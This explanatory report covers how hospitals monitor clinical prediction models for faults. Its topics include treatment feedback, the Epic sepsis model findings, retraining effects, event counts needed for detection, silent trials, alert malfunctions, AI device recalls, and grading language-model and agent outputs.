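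The alarm can also show that an existing review no longer represents the hospital's patients. Kore and colleagues imagine a hospital where 90% of patients are men, and where staff check the model's alerts on 90 men and 10 women each month. If 7 of the men's alerts and 2 of the women's are wrong, the error rate is 9%. If women came to make up 90% of the patients and staff kept checking 90 men and 10 women, the measured error rate would still be 9%, but the true rate would be about 19%. (The paper gives 9.8% and 23%, which do not follow from its counts.) An analyst who knows the mix has changed can draw a new sample, even if the model has not become worse for either sex.

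## Whether accuracy can be measured once clinicians act on alerts

Care prompted by a model's score can change the outcome that analysts later use to judge the score, an effect known as treatment feedback. A correct alert can look like a false alarm in a chart review because treatment prevented the deterioration. Suppose a monitoring model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate under ordinary care. If nobody sees the alerts, 40 deteriorate and the positive predictive value is 40%. If staff see the alerts and prompt care prevents 20 of those deteriorations, the measured positive predictive value falls to 20%, even though the model hasn't changed and 20 patients are better off.

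Other measures fall with it. Suppose the hospital has another 900 patients without an alert, of whom 20 deteriorate:

| | Flagged patients who deteriorate | Others who deteriorate | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff do not see the alerts | 40 | 20 | 40% | 67% | 0.80 |
| Prompt care saves 20 | 20 | 20 | 20% | 50% | 0.71 |
| Prompt care saves 38 | 2 | 20 | 2% | 9% | 0.50 |

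(The AUROC treats the model as giving only two scores, flagged or not.)

In the last row, the alerts prevent almost every deterioration they could, so the model appears no better than chance. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) state in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* that, in general, the better a model and the resulting care work, the faster the model will seem to degrade. Conversely, if tired staff stop answering alerts, the positive predictive value rises from 20% back to 40%, which looks like an improvement on the chart.

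### A score that follows the treatment

Treatment can also make a useless score look accurate. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders tests and drugs, and those orders may raise the score past the alert threshold two hours before the patient meets the formal criteria. An analyst then counts the alert as correct and early, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis.

The Michigan study by Kamran and colleagues shows how much the Epic Sepsis Model's accuracy depends on which scores analysts count. In 85% of the hospital stays with sepsis, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the sepsis criteria.

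| Scores counted | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 |
| Before an order for fluids | 0.61 |
| Before the first treatment order (antibiotics or fluids) | 0.55 |
| Before an order for a blood culture | 0.53 |
| Before the first test order (lactate or blood culture) | 0.49 |
| Before any of these orders and before the criteria | 0.47 |

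At the hospital's alert threshold, sensitivity fell from 79% in the first row to 38% in the second and 20% in the last. Positive predictive value fell from 16% to 8% and then 5%. Since 4.9% of all stays involved sepsis, alerts sent to randomly chosen patients would have been right about as often as those in the last row.

Clinicians' suspicions don't explain the whole fall, because earlier predictions are also harder. The typical sepsis patient's record held 22 orders when the first sign of suspicion appeared and 79 when the patient met the criteria. To allow for this, the team built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, age and similar details, and past visits, without using orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 at the later point to 0.51 at the earlier one, while the Epic model's fell by 0.15. On this rough comparison, more than half of the Epic model's drop might have occurred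 even if it had not used doctors' orders.

The method of scoring each stay may also have affected the results. Kamran and colleagues took the highest score before the cut-off, and a longer period gives a score more chances to be high. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within 5 hours of admission, while half of the other patients stayed for more than 86 hours. This may help explain an AUROC below 0.5, which means that patients who later developed sepsis tended to score slightly lower than the rest. The same method could also inflate the 0.87, because sepsis patients stayed much longer overall. The exact figures are therefore less certain than the main finding that the model gave little warning before clinicians had begun to act.

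Even if the model's alerts prevented some cases of sepsis, that probably didn't lower its score much. The earlier Michigan study by Wong and colleagues left out the stays in which staff could have received an alert, and found almost the same AUROC. Epic replied, according to Becker's Hospital Review, that hospitals with different workflows had published positive effects on patients' outcomes. That could be true even if most alerts come late, but it needs evidence from outcomes and doesn't change the accuracy figures.

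Even the usual cut-off, the moment when a patient meets the criteria, may be too generous. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of real sepsis cases and chose when to start antibiotics, on average 7 hours before the patient met a standard definition of sepsis. Most validation studies would count an alert two hours before that point as early, but it would come five hours after the average time these clinicians chose.

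### Retraining on patients whom the model helped

A hospital that sees accuracy fall will often retrain the model on recent records. With treatment feedback, those records understate the risk patients would face without prompt care. Of the 100 flagged patients in the example, 80 now stay well, so a retrained model learns that their low blood pressure and fast breathing carry a 20% risk, which is true only with prompt care. If the lower score no longer triggers an alert, the prompt care stops and the risk returns to 40%.

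Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, simulated this with records of 130,000 intensive care admissions at two American health systems. Their models predicted death or acute kidney injury in the first five days. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) summarises the results:

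| Simulated use | Result |
|---|---|
| The hospital uses a model that predicts death, then retrains it once | The model loses 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| The hospital uses a kidney injury model, then builds a new model to predict death | The new model loses 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| The hospital uses both models at once | Each lowers the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

(Specificity is the share of patients without the event whom the model correctly leaves unflagged, so a loss means more false alarms.)

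The second result may be the most troubling for hospitals, because the damaged model had never been in use. Preventing kidney injury also prevents some of the deaths that would have followed it, so the records no longer show how dangerous the early signs were. In the third case, if a kidney alert leads a doctor to give fluids, a risk of death calculated from the earlier measurements is already out of date. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* says that predictions should use freshly gathered data, though gathering it can be costly or impractical. A monitoring model that recomputes every 15 minutes would avoid some of this error, but not where it carries old laboratory values forward.

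These losses come from simulations, which must assume how often clinicians follow a model and how well the treatment works. If alerts change few outcomes, retraining on the records will do little harm of this kind. The wide ranges are a reason for a hospital to simulate its own updates, as Vaid and colleagues recommend, rather than expect a 39% loss.

In *Performative Risk Control*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a procedure that recalibrates a model in steps while allowing for the effect of its predictions on outcomes, and they prove that the risk of error stays within a chosen limit. They tested it on predictions of credit default, where a bank can wait to see how borrowers react to each step. On a ward, each step would expose patients to a threshold that might be wrong.

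### Accuracy that holds while patients do worse

A model can also stay accurate while harming patients. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) imagine a hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It builds a model of six-month survival and reserves treatment for those likely to live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients whom radiotherapy was helping.

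Suppose 60 of 100 patients with slow tumours survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of 100 patients with fast tumours, 40 survive with it and 20 without. When everyone gets treatment, the model has an AUROC of 0.60. Under the new policy, patients with fast tumours go untreated and 20 more of them die. The AUROC rises to 0.71 because all the extra deaths are among patients the model rated as higher risk.

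Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that the change in AUROC can reveal whether such a policy helped or harmed, but the direction depends on what the hospital did before:

| New policy | Earlier policy | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat only high-risk patients | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat only high-risk patients | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat only low-risk patients | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
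| Treat only low-risk patients | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the last row. Ward alerts seem to fit the first, since a high score brings extra care, and a falling AUROC would then be a good sign. But a low score may lead nurses to check a patient less often, which resembles the second row. Suppose that in the earlier example the alerts prevent no deteriorations, and neglect raises deteriorations among the 900 other patients from 20 to 40. The AUROC falls from 0.80 to 0.72, almost exactly as it did when prompt care prevented 20 deteriorations. The total number of deteriorations is 80 with neglect and 40 with prompt care, so a hospital has to count them to tell the two cases apart.

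The proofs also assume that the model divides patients into two groups, that either everyone or no one previously got the treatment, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Few wards meet those conditions. The paper recommends its table only for judging past harm from models that hospitals introduced without a proper trial.

Their result on calibration is easier to apply. A model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction has not usefully changed treatment. Either staff treated the same patients as before, or the changes in treatment did not affect the outcome. In the opening example, a model that predicts 40% for the flagged patients can stay calibrated only if 40 of them still deteriorate.

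This applies when comparing results from before and after the alerts were introduced. A CUSUM chart that starts after that date, from a baseline of 20%, can stay flat while the alerts continue to save people. Because the chart tests the model and the staff's response together, a signal doesn't show which of them has got worse.

### Judging the model on untreated patients

Reviewers can avoid treatment feedback by measuring accuracy only in patients whose care the alert did not change. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, worked out when this is valid. They used TREWS as their example and defined its task as predicting septic shock under standard care. Reviewers can check such predictions against the outcomes of patients who got no extra treatment.

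Most untreated patients have low scores, so their AUROC or overall error rate is a poor guide to the model's accuracy for everyone else. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues therefore compare outcomes over time among untreated patients with the same score. If 30% of untreated patients with a predicted risk of 30% used to deteriorate and 45% do now, something has changed. This conclusion requires one of two assumptions.

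Under conditional exchangeability, doctors' choices among patients with the same score (and the same recorded details, if the analyst includes them) have nothing to do with how those patients would fare untreated. That fails whenever a doctor treats the one who looks grey. The alternative, time-constant selection bias, lets doctors act on such unrecorded signs as long as the resulting error stays the same:

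(risk without treatment for all patients with score q) − (risk among untreated patients with score q) = h(q)

Here h may differ from score to score but not from month to month. Suppose patients with a predicted risk of 30% really have that risk, but doctors treat the sickest, so only 20% of the rest deteriorate, a gap of 10 points. If the figure for untreated patients later rises to 30%, the risk for the whole group must have risen to 40%, because the gap is assumed constant.

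The assumption that the gap stays constant is most likely to fail when the model starts to go wrong, which is when the hospital needs it. Doctors who begin to distrust the model may rely more on their own impressions, which changes the gap. In a simulation of this situation, the alarm came later, and the delay was longest when the doctors' behavior and the model's performance changed at the same time.

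Monitoring is also harder when doctors rely heavily on the model. When simulated doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, hardly any untreated high-risk patients were left to study, so a change that mainly affected high-risk patients took much longer to detect. On real records, the method detected that a calculator for nausea after surgery had lost calibration during the COVID-19 pandemic. That result may not apply to sepsis, because doctors can leave many patients at risk of nausea untreated, but few patients with a high sepsis score go without extra care.

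### Weighting the few who went untreated

Analysts can instead use each untreated patient to represent similar patients who were treated. Suppose doctors treat 80 of 100 flagged patients, and 8 of the other 20 deteriorate. Each untreated patient had a 20% chance of going untreated, so each counts five times. This gives an estimate of 40 deteriorations per 100 patients, which matches the true positive predictive value if the treated and untreated patients were equally sick. If doctors left those 20 untreated because they looked well, perhaps only 4 would deteriorate, and the estimate of 20% would be too low. If doctors treat 98 of the 100, each remaining patient counts 50 times, so the estimate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

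Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, build such weights into a CUSUM. For each flagged patient, the chart adds

c − 1/p if the patient went untreated and had the event,

c in every other case,

where c is the lowest acceptable positive predictive value and p is the patient's chance of going untreated. With c at 35% and p at 20%, an untreated patient who deteriorates lowers the chart by 4.65, and anyone else raises it by 0.35. If the true value is 40%, the average step is −0.05. If it drops to 20%, the average becomes +0.15 and the chart climbs.

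They compare six procedures, using a model that predicts readmission within 30 days and a choice of whether to book a follow-up appointment. The procedures are three kinds of test, each with one version for appointments assigned by doctors and another for appointments assigned at random. In the table, "positivity" means that every patient has some chance of each option.

| What the chart tests | Assumptions if doctors decide | Assumptions if chance decides |
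|---|---|---|
| Average predictive values stay above a limit | Positivity and conditional exchangeability | Positivity |
| Predictive values stay above a limit in each chosen group | Positivity and conditional exchangeability | Positivity |
| Predicted risks are not too extreme for any group | Conditional exchangeability | None |

The top two tests also need a preliminary study of which patients doctors treat, unless treatment is assigned at random. The last test looks for overconfidence, such as a predicted risk of 80% for patients whose true risk is 60%. It needs no weights, so rare treatment decisions affect it less, but it doesn't track a familiar measure of accuracy. It can also raise an alarm because the model was badly calibrated for some small group from the start.

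In simulations, an ordinary chart that ignored treatment was the fastest to signal when risk changed for everyone, partly because treatment had already lowered the positive predictive value, but it was among the slowest in some other cases. The overconfidence test was consistently the best of the valid methods. Randomising treatment sped up detection of a change among patients with an appointment but slowed it among those without one, because it left fewer patients without an appointment. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues conclude that the overconfidence test on ordinary records is a reasonable choice for their example.

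These procedures would be harder to use on a ward. They need two predictions for each patient, one for each treatment option, while most monitoring models give a single score. They also treat each patient as one decision, but a sepsis patient may get fluids at noon, antibiotics at two and a new score every 15 minutes. Analysts cannot confirm from the records that doctors had no unrecorded reasons for their choices. A hospital also could not choose at random who gets antibiotics for suspected sepsis, although it could book follow-up appointments that way.

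### Recording treatment, and withholding alerts

All the methods that use ordinary records require data on what staff did and when. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025) find in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* that most monitoring research covers only a model's inputs, predictions and outcome labels. A hospital would also have to log when an alert reached someone, who opened it and which treatments followed. Vaid and colleagues want health systems to track every patient whose care a prediction affected, partly so that developers can keep those records out of later training data.

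Lenert and colleagues go further and propose building treatment into the model, so that it predicts the risk with and without a given treatment. But if developers simply add antibiotics as an input, the model learns that patients on antibiotics often have sepsis, and its score follows the doctor's decision. This may be part of what went wrong with the Epic model, which used antibiotics as a predictor. To estimate what antibiotics do, developers need either a randomised trial or records that contain the doctor's reasons for giving them. A log also omits care that nobody writes down, such as a nurse looking in on a patient more often.

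A random holdout needs none of these assumptions about doctors' reasons, because the outcomes of flagged patients whose alerts are withheld show how accurate the model is under ordinary care. But even to measure a positive predictive value of 40% to within 5 percentage points, a hospital would have to withhold about 370 alerts. If prompt care works as well as in the opening example, about 74 of those patients would suffer a deterioration that an alert would have prevented.

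Withholding alerts also doesn't solve the problem of scores that follow treatment. A doctor who already suspects sepsis will order a blood culture whether or not an alert arrives, and that order will raise the score in both groups. To find out whether the model's warnings came in time, the analyst still has to discard scores recorded after the order.

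## Whether a fault can be found before patients are harmed

Even if a hospital has overcome treatment feedback and knows whether its monitoring model gave a useful alert for every patient who deteriorated, one missed patient is weak evidence of a fault. A model with 80% sensitivity misses one event in five when it is working normally. The analyst has to wait for more events, and a faulty model keeps missing patients in the meantime.

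### How many patients it takes

To detect a fall in sensitivity, an analyst needs roughly this many patients who had the event:

n = ((1.645 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 · √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁))²

Here p₀ is the old sensitivity and p₁ is the new one. The first constant keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% in a test that looks only for a fall in sensitivity, and the second gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall. For a fall from 80% to 60%, n is about 29. Among 29 such patients, a working model misses about 6 and the faulty one about 12, so the analyst can raise the alarm at 10 misses. A working model misses 10 or more patients 5% of the time, and the faulty one does so 79% of the time.

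A ward with five events a month needs about six months to collect 29, while a hospital network with 100 a month needs about nine days. In both, the faulty model misses about six more events (20% of 29) than a working one would. Not all of those patients come to harm, since a nurse may notice the problem without an alert.

| Sensitivity falls from 80% to | Events needed | Ward, 5 a month | Network, 100 a month | Extra events missed |
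|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 29 | 6 months | 9 days | 6 |
| 70% | 109 | 22 months | 33 days | 11 |
| 75% | 418 | 7 years | 4 months | 21 |

When the drop in the model's sensitivity is half as large, the analyst needs about four times as many events to be confident of the fault, and the model misses about twice as many extra patients in the meantime. A small fault can therefore do more harm than a large one before anyone finds it.

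Pooling data across hospitals finds a fault sooner, but about the same number of patients are exposed before the alarm, because the test needs 29 events wherever they occur. Pooling does spare patients if the hospitals share a fault and would otherwise each test alone. Twenty wards testing separately would miss a total of about 120 extra events before all of them found the fault. But if only one of the 20 wards has the fault and its sensitivity falls to 60%, the pooled sensitivity drops only from 80% to 79%, and the network would need about 10,000 events, or more than eight years, to detect that. A network therefore has to test both the pooled figures and each site's own.

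Detection is also slow when events are rare or a group of patients is small. If a hospital has one cardiac arrest a month, it takes nearly two and a half years to record 29. A group that accounts for 3% of the network's events has three a month, so detecting the same fall within that group takes about ten months.

All these times hold only if the analyst learns each outcome immediately. If staff need 30 days to confirm what happened, the ward has five more events in that time and misses one more patient than it should, while the network has 100 more events and misses 20 more patients. The delay therefore undoes much of the benefit of the network's faster test.

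An analyst can test earlier and more often instead of waiting for all 29 events, but each test adds another chance of a false alarm. With six planned tests and the 5% false-alarm risk divided equally among them, the last test needs about 47 events instead of 29, although a severe fault may show up at the first. Dolin and colleagues list planned repeated testing among the ways to reduce the number of labels needed, and statisticians have designs that need fewer events than dividing the risk equally.

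A tighter limit also lets the hospital find a fault sooner. If the hospital accepts a 20% chance of a false alarm per test, it needs only about 14 events, which halves both the wait and the number of extra patients missed. If it tests one batch of patients after another, the ward would then have a false alarm about every 14 months instead of every ten years. Earlier detection seems worth that increase. The network would have a false alarm every three weeks instead of every six months, which is harder to justify.

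### Running the model where nobody can see it

A hospital can't protect the first patients by charting missed events, because the chart depends on those patients' outcomes. To protect them, it has to find the fault before staff see the scores or come to rely on them. Running the AI silently, with its scores hidden from staff, takes as many events as any other test, but a wrong score harms nobody.

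In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe a model that failed completely at this stage. They had built it at a Toronto children's hospital to predict from ultrasound images which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery.

| Test | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past images held back from training | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent run | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
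| Same images, with age and side of the body added to the model | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| Same images, saved in the original file format | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Second silent run, after retraining | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

(The last two rows are for the version of the model that used only images.)

In the first silent run, the model flagged every kidney, so a hospital that checked only sensitivity would have seen a perfect result. The team first suspected differences in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and more often had the blockage on the right. Both differences were statistically significant, but adjusting for them hardly helped. The main cause was that the training images were JPEG files and many of the new ones were PNG files. Saving the new images as JPEGs restored most of the accuracy. The 523 kidney images in the first run came from only 150 patients, so the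 figures are less precise than they look, but chance can't explain a fall to 0.50.

Silent running is good at exposing differences between the development data and the live data, as it also did for Michigan's infection model. It can't reveal a phone that receives no messages, a nurse who misreads the score, or a fault that begins after the hospital switches on the alerts. *AI as an intervention* therefore treats silent trials as preparation for a trial of the model's effect on patients.

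A short silent run may also contain too few events to be reassuring. On the ward with five events a month, a one-month run would reveal little except total failure. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month run of a model that predicts how long children will stay in hospital, covering 1,052 admissions. A review summarised in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) found large differences in how researchers conduct silent trials and measure success, and no clear guidelines.

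### Replaying past cases after an update

Before a software update goes live, engineers can run the new version on stored cases and compare its scores with the old version's and with the known outcomes. A network with 1,200 events from the past year could detect a fall in sensitivity from 80% to about 77% without waiting for new patients. The ward, with 60 events, could detect only a fall of about 14 points or more. The same test would also show when an old alert threshold doesn't suit a new version's scale, as with eCART.

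There is good reason to test at this point. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, investigated failed alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The causes included a changed laboratory code, a change to the drug dictionary and an accidental edit of an alert's rules. According to AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, alert errors later collected from several institutions most often began when a new rule was introduced. These were mostly simple rules rather than AI, but a monitoring model depends on the same codes.

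Replaying stored cases misses faults in the live data feed if those cases come from the hospital's corrected records. Engineers therefore need to save the inputs as the model received them, with timestamps. Even then, the old cases can't contain next month's new code or a disease nobody has seen yet. Treatment feedback also affects replay.

### Refusing to score, releasing slowly and falling back

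An automatic input check can withhold a score when its inputs are missing or too old. It would catch the broken potassium feed, which otherwise goes unnoticed because the model reuses the last result. Bern's hospital similarly withholds alerts during a patient's first hour in intensive care, though it does so to avoid false alarms.

Strict rules would block too many scores. If 80% of patients have a new potassium result each day, a rule that rejects results more than a day old leaves one patient in five without a score on a normal day. Many of them would be patients nobody is worried about, for whom a warning would be most valuable. It seems better to block a single patient's score only when an input that strongly affects it is out of date, and to block the whole ward's scores when the share of new results suddenly drops. The screen should then show that there is no score, or staff may take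 the lack of an alert as good news.

Input checks also pass wrong values that look valid. In *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022) describe nine faults in alerts that depended on how a drug enters the body. Some alerts fired wrongly and others failed to fire. A common cause was that the lists behind the alerts included routes by which a drug doesn't reach the whole body. An alert meant for tablets might then react to a skin cream, even though every code is genuine and up to date.

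In a staged release, one ward gets the new version before the others. This limits the damage from faults that are obvious within hours, such as a crash or a tenfold rise in alerts. It protects patients much less from a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 60%, because the new version must still miss about six extra patients in the first ward before the test detects the fall, and detection takes six months instead of nine days. Staging helps more when outcomes arrive late, since fewer patients are exposed during the delay. It can also miss a fault that depends on equipment the first ward doesn't have. Including a small, unusual site among the first few would reduce that risk.

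A fallback is a simpler score that staff can use when the model fails, while engineers look for the cause. It doesn't find faults itself. At Yale, NEWS2 caught 65% of deteriorations, 11 percentage points below eCART. If those figures held elsewhere, the network would detect about 11 fewer deteriorations a month after switching to NEWS2, so it shouldn't switch at every false alarm. But NEWS2 would still do better than a model whose detection rate had fallen to 60%. Michigan probably lost little when it switched off its weak sepsis model in 2020. An automatic NEWS2 uses the same blood pressure feed as the model and can fail with it, so nurses need to stay in practice at calculating the score by hand.

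There seems to be no published case showing that replay, staged release or a fallback protected patients from a faulty monitoring model. The argument for these measures is based mainly on how the faults arise. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models in routine use.

### When the only sign is silence

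Staff notice wrong alerts but can easily miss that alerts have stopped, because a quiet shift may mean either that the patients are well or that the alert system is broken. Wright and colleagues found that malfunctions often lasted a long time and that failures to fire were particularly hard to detect. They also surveyed hospitals' chief medical information officers. Miliard reports in *Clinical decision support malfunctions are widespread and persistent, AMIA says* that 27 of 29 (93%) had seen at least one malfunction, and two-thirds saw them every year.

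Hospitals rely heavily on complaints to find such faults. Healthcare IT News' *How 'cranky comments' can help spot CDS alert errors* describes a collection of 68 alert malfunctions. They were most commonly found through user reports, such as calls to the help desk. Researchers found five more by reading the reasons clinicians typed when they overrode an alert. Clinicians cannot override an alert that never appears, so reading these comments will mainly reveal alerts that fire wrongly. For the same reason, the collection probably includes too few alerts that failed to appear.

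Counting alerts is a better way to detect that a model has stopped sending them. If alerts arrive at random times, any given gap has about a 5% chance of being at least three times the average length when nothing is wrong. A hospital that sends 30 alerts a day would reach that point in under two and a half hours, but a small ward with one alert a week would need three weeks. Engineers can shorten the wait by keeping a fictitious patient in the system whose readings should always set off an alert, and checking every day that the alert arrives. This check won't detect a model that has stopped sending alerts for only some real patients.

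In June 2026, KFF Health News reported that software at Erlanger Baroness Hospital in Tennessee had failed to alert staff to drug theft. The software, Sentri7, compares records from drug cabinets with patients' records to find stolen drugs, and doesn't monitor patients. CBS News' *At a Tennessee hospital, a nurse stole fentanyl and AI missed it* recounts that a nurse anaesthetist admitted to state investigators that he had begun taking leftover fentanyl in March 2025, once or twice a week at first and daily by June. Around 30 June, colleagues saw him slurring his words and swaying with his eyes closed. The hospital then audited four months of his records and found about five occasions when the software had failed to flag missing drugs, along with other discrepancies it should have flagged.

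The cause is disputed. The state nursing board wrote that the software was in its "initial learning phase". An executive at its maker, Wolters Kluwer, did not discuss Erlanger but said the software has no such phase because the company trains it on 9 to 12 months of a hospital's past data. One consultant suspected user error. A drug security pharmacist at Johns Hopkins said such software works less well in operating rooms, where staff dispense and record drugs differently. His explanation is plausible, but neither the hospital nor the company has released enough information to test it.

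In a 2022 study of past cases, the software found all 22 nurses whom ten hospitals already knew to have stolen drugs, some of them more than a year before people did. The lead author worked for the company that owned the software at the time. A test on known thieves also can't measure how many unknown ones the software misses. There must have been dozens of thefts at Erlanger, far more than the five missed flags, so many of them may have left no trace in the records. Colleagues caught the nurse by watching him.

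### What incident reports and recalls reveal

Public records of device failures give a wider view, though mostly of other kinds of medical AI. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 devices, 692 of them in radiology, until August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43, typically 458 days after approval. A recall can mean correcting a device as well as removing it. The researchers also searched for problem reports in the FDA's incident database and for safety notices in 18 European countries.

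| Problem reports or safety notices | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 77 | 21 (27%) |
| None | 826 | 22 (3%) |

A report is thus a strong warning sign, but about half of the recalled devices had none. The search matched devices by name, so it may have missed some reports. The other faults were presumably found through the manufacturers' own tests or complaints that never reached a public database.

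Many of the faults behind device recalls seem to have been there from the start. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, sorted 162 recalls by recorded cause. Software design accounted for 68 and software changes for 7, while manufacturers were still investigating 37. Silent running is more likely than a control chart to expose a design fault.

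Only two of the 162 recalls were attributed to use error. Yet in the study by Ren and colleagues, problems with how people used a device were the type reported most often among recalled devices, affecting 12 of the 43. The two studies classify different things, but manufacturers may also record a confusing screen as a design fault rather than as use error.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 AI-enabled devices. Wrong diagnoses or measurements accounted for 109 of the recalls. In 79 cases (43%), the recall came within a year of the device's clearance, about twice the rate for all devices cleared by the same route. These early recalls are consistent with faults present from the start, but the 43% figure may exaggerate the pattern because many AI devices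 are too new to have had a late recall. When the study ended, 108 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

Incident reports are harder to interpret than recalls. Tom's Hardware's *Adding AI to sinus surgery system saw malfunctions rocket*, based on a Reuters investigation, says malfunction reports for the TruDi surgical navigation system rose from 8 to 100 after it gained AI. The system's owner told Reuters, in *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, that no credible evidence linked the AI to any injury. Nobody can calculate a failure rate without knowing how many operations used the system before and after the change. *From model failure to system harm* identifies this as a general weakness of incident counts, which also often fail to separate the AI's contribution from that of the rest of the device.

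Drift is particularly unlikely to appear in these reports. The FDA's form asks about malfunctions, injuries and deaths, and a gradual loss of accuracy in one group of patients fits none of these well. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) linked 943 reports to a set of 823 AI devices, and fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports. Two deaths were reported, and the reporters said neither was related to the device. The date of the event was missing from 32% of the reports, so those reports can't be used to work out how long a fault had lasted before somebody noticed.

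## Whether these methods work for language models and agents

Control charts, shift tests and stability measures need an output that is a number or a category, such as a risk score or a yes-or-no answer. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, produces text instead. Hospitals can use one to summarise a patient's record, suggest a diagnosis or answer patients' questions. An agent also chooses its next steps, such as which test to order, until it reaches a result.

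If a language model writes that sepsis is possible but pneumonia is more likely, its output has no number to compare with an alert threshold or add to a CUSUM. One paragraph may contain five correct statements and a wrong dose. It may also leave out an allergy, which a reader can only spot by checking the record.

A model's answer can also change when the patient's condition hasn't. In CAREBench, a language model gave the least steady risk scores of the six models. In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran MIRA-v2, an agent that works through a case in text, five times on the same records. Using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, MIRA-v2 correctly diagnosed between six and nine of the nine patients with meningitis, depending on the run. A hospital that saw a similar drop from one month to the next might mistake this variation for a fault.

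Hospitals often don't control the model either. Many products send requests to a language model that another company runs, and that company may replace the model while the product's name and interface stay the same.

### Grading a sample of the text

A clinician's judgment can replace an outcome label. Staff compare a random sample of outputs with the patients' records and count those with a serious error, which they can plot on an ordinary control chart. Summaries have an advantage over risk scores here because the correct answer is already in the record, so staff don't have to wait for it and treatment can't change it. For a suggested diagnosis, staff still have to compare the output with what the patient turned out to have.

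The drawback is the staff time required. If 2% of summaries contain a serious error and the rate doubles to 4%, staff have to read about 390 summaries for an 80% chance of detecting the change, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. When Bao and colleagues asked intensive care clinicians to review an agent's predictions, each review typically took 1.2 minutes, after 3.4 minutes spent on the clinician's own prediction. At 4.6 minutes each, 390 reviews would take about 30 hours.

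A second language model could do the grading, as ChatGPT did when it monitored a brain-bleed detector in the study by Rohren and colleagues. But a grader can make mistakes too. The table shows results for 1,000 outputs and a hypothetical grader that catches 90% of serious errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct outputs. In the last row, an update has made the grader stricter, so it wrongly flags 7% of correct outputs.

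| | Outputs with a serious error | Errors flagged | Correct outputs flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 | 18 | 49 | 6.7% |
| Errors double | 40 | 36 | 48 | 8.4% |
| Grader becomes stricter | 20 | 18 | 69 | 8.7% |

When errors double, the number of flagged outputs rises by only about a quarter, and a harmless change in the grader can cause a similar rise. To tell which has happened, clinicians need to check a random sample of both flagged and unflagged outputs. Engineers should also regularly rerun the grader on a fixed set of outputs with known errors. A grader built on the same language model as the product may miss the product's errors, just as the five brain-scan models all agreed with a detector that was wrong.

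Staff have to grade a conversation as a whole. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary of an FDA discussion paper, lists the agency's concerns, including that a chat may become more directive as it goes on. A grader who sees only single messages could miss that. Twenty messages with one patient should count as one case, for the same reason that 240 hourly scores from one stay should. If the system advises patients whether to seek urgent care, staff can count missed events, when it failed to send someone who needed to go, and false alarms, when it sent someone who didn't.

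Developers can also leave decisions to a fixed protocol instead of the language model. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA cleared a product called UpDoc in December 2025 that converses with the user but follows such a protocol. Analysts can monitor the protocol's decisions like those of any other program.

### An agent that gives every option a probability

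Decision2Care, the agent that Bao and colleagues built, makes decisions without writing text. A decision model reads the information known about the patient and gives a probability for each option on a list, or for a yes-or-no statement such as "this test should be ordered now". A controller, an ordinary program with fixed rules, carries out the most probable action and orders a test if the probability that it should be ordered reaches 0.5. The controller then adds the result to the known information and starts the next round. When making the final diagnosis becomes the most probable action, the agent picks a code from the standard classification of diseases. The average case takes 233 questions, and the agent logs each one with the information available at that point, the probabilities and the rule.

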